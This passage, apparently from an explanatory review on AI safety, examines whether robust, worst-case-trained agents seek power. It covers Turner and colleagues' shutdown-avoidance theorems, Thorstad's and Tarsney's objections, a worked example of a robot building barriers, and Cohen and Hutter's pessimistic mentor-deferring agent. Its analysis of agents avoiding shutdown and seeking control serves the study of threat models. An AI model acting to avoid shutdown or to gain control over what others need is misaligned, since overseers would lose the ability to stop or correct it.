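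Their notion of robustness is informal and doesn't require planning for the single worst case, so the argument doesn't directly concern the training methods of Pinto or Tessler and their colleagues. But it suggests comparing the ways a robot could protect itself. It could use a barrier, a spare route or a rescue rope, and only some of these give it control over anything that other agents need.

### Objections to the power-seeking argument

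*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three easily confused claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that agents will pursue power, and, most strongly, that they will pursue so much of it that humanity permanently loses control if they succeed. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank for it because he also cares about other people and the law.

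He makes three objections to the argument from Turner and colleagues' theorems:

- The theorems concern whether agents avoid shutdown. This matters for whether people could stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but it does not show that agents will try.
- Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. With enough states in Dreamland, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is an easy solution to the problem, or counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.
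- A given agent maximises its own reward function, not rearranged versions of it. Knowing what most rearrangements favour therefore reveals little about what that agent will do.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipated the last objection. They accept that designers try to choose good reward functions, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but warns that the claim may predict little, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

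The barrier argument avoids the objections about Dreamland and rearranged rewards, since it uses one known reward function and doesn't count states. It still leaves open how much power an agent would seek, because wanting a barrier on one ledge is much less than wanting control of the whole mountain.

Suppose the robot can build any number of barriers, and each takes one step to build and cuts the worst-case fall probability to a tenth of its previous value. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robust robot starts from a probability of 0.2 and builds two barriers. A third would raise the value of the ledge from 19.65 to 19.96, but the one-step delay would reduce that to 17.97. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot builds four. An ordinary robot that starts from 0.02 now also benefits from building barriers, and it builds one when the discount factor is 0.9.

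More patient agents therefore seek more control, which fits Turner and colleagues' conjecture for γ close to 1. But in this example the incentive disappears once the remaining risk is small. It could persist if the adversary kept finding new attacks, as the adversaries trained against KataGo did.

### The case that caution leads to inaction

An agent trained for the worst case might instead avoid changing anything, because any change could go wrong. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves a version of this for an idealised agent.

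The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. At every step, it selects the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 per cent. It then plans for the worst of these models. It can also defer to a mentor, such as a person, who chooses the action instead. It always defers when its own best plan has a worst-case value of zero. Otherwise, it is more likely to defer when the mentor might achieve much more.

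For any event that has never happened, such as the robot building a barrier, one possible model matches the real world exactly until the event happens, then gives zero reward forever. Past experience can't count against this model, because it has matched the real world so far. If β is high enough, the model stays in the group, and every plan that would cause the event straight away has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

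Cohen and Hutter show that the probability of the agent never causing a given new event by itself is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(cw),

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true model and c is the initial weight of the disaster model relative to the true one. If w is 0.5 and c is 0.001, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β = 0.999995. They also prove that, with high probability, causing the new event is not useful to the agent as a means to reward, a result they title "Change is useless".

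This result is consistent with the barrier example because the two use different uncertainty sets. The robust robot on the ledge is uncertain about the fall probability but certain that the barrier works. Cohen and Hutter's agent also considers it possible that the first barrier ever built will end all reward, so it stays on the path, which is worth 10. For this agent, no new action meets the third condition, that the action works even in the worst case.

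Robust MDPs usually resemble the ledge. Cohen and Hutter point out that the standard methods assume the transition probabilities are roughly known in every state, including failure states that a cautious agent should never have visited. A designer who writes down those probabilities also decides, perhaps without noticing, whether the agent can rely on barriers, locks and other means of control.

Cohen and Hutter's agent does not have to stay passive. If the mentor builds a barrier and rewards continue, that experience rules out the disaster model, and the agent may then build barriers itself. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less. In one example, it outperforms a mentor who tosses a coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and ½, because it learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

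But a mentor who often takes control of the environment could teach the agent to do the same, so the guarantee depends on the mentor's example. The agent is also impractical to compute except with very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier finding by Gaskett that extreme pessimism did more harm than good in practice.

Another reply is that doing nothing may also be dangerous. One can as easily write down a model in which everyone who fails to build a barrier loses all future reward as one in which building a barrier causes disaster. If both models are in the group, every plan has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent defers to the mentor. Without a mentor, its pessimism gives it no reason to prefer inaction.

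Inaction makes the most sense when the agent can retreat somewhere safe, as the robot on the ledge can retreat to the path. If the adversary could also make the robot fall from the path with probability 0.05 at each step, the path would be worth 6.90, less than the 7.14 the ledge is worth in the worst case. The robot would then keep trying to build its barrier even if the adversary sabotaged nine attempts out of ten.
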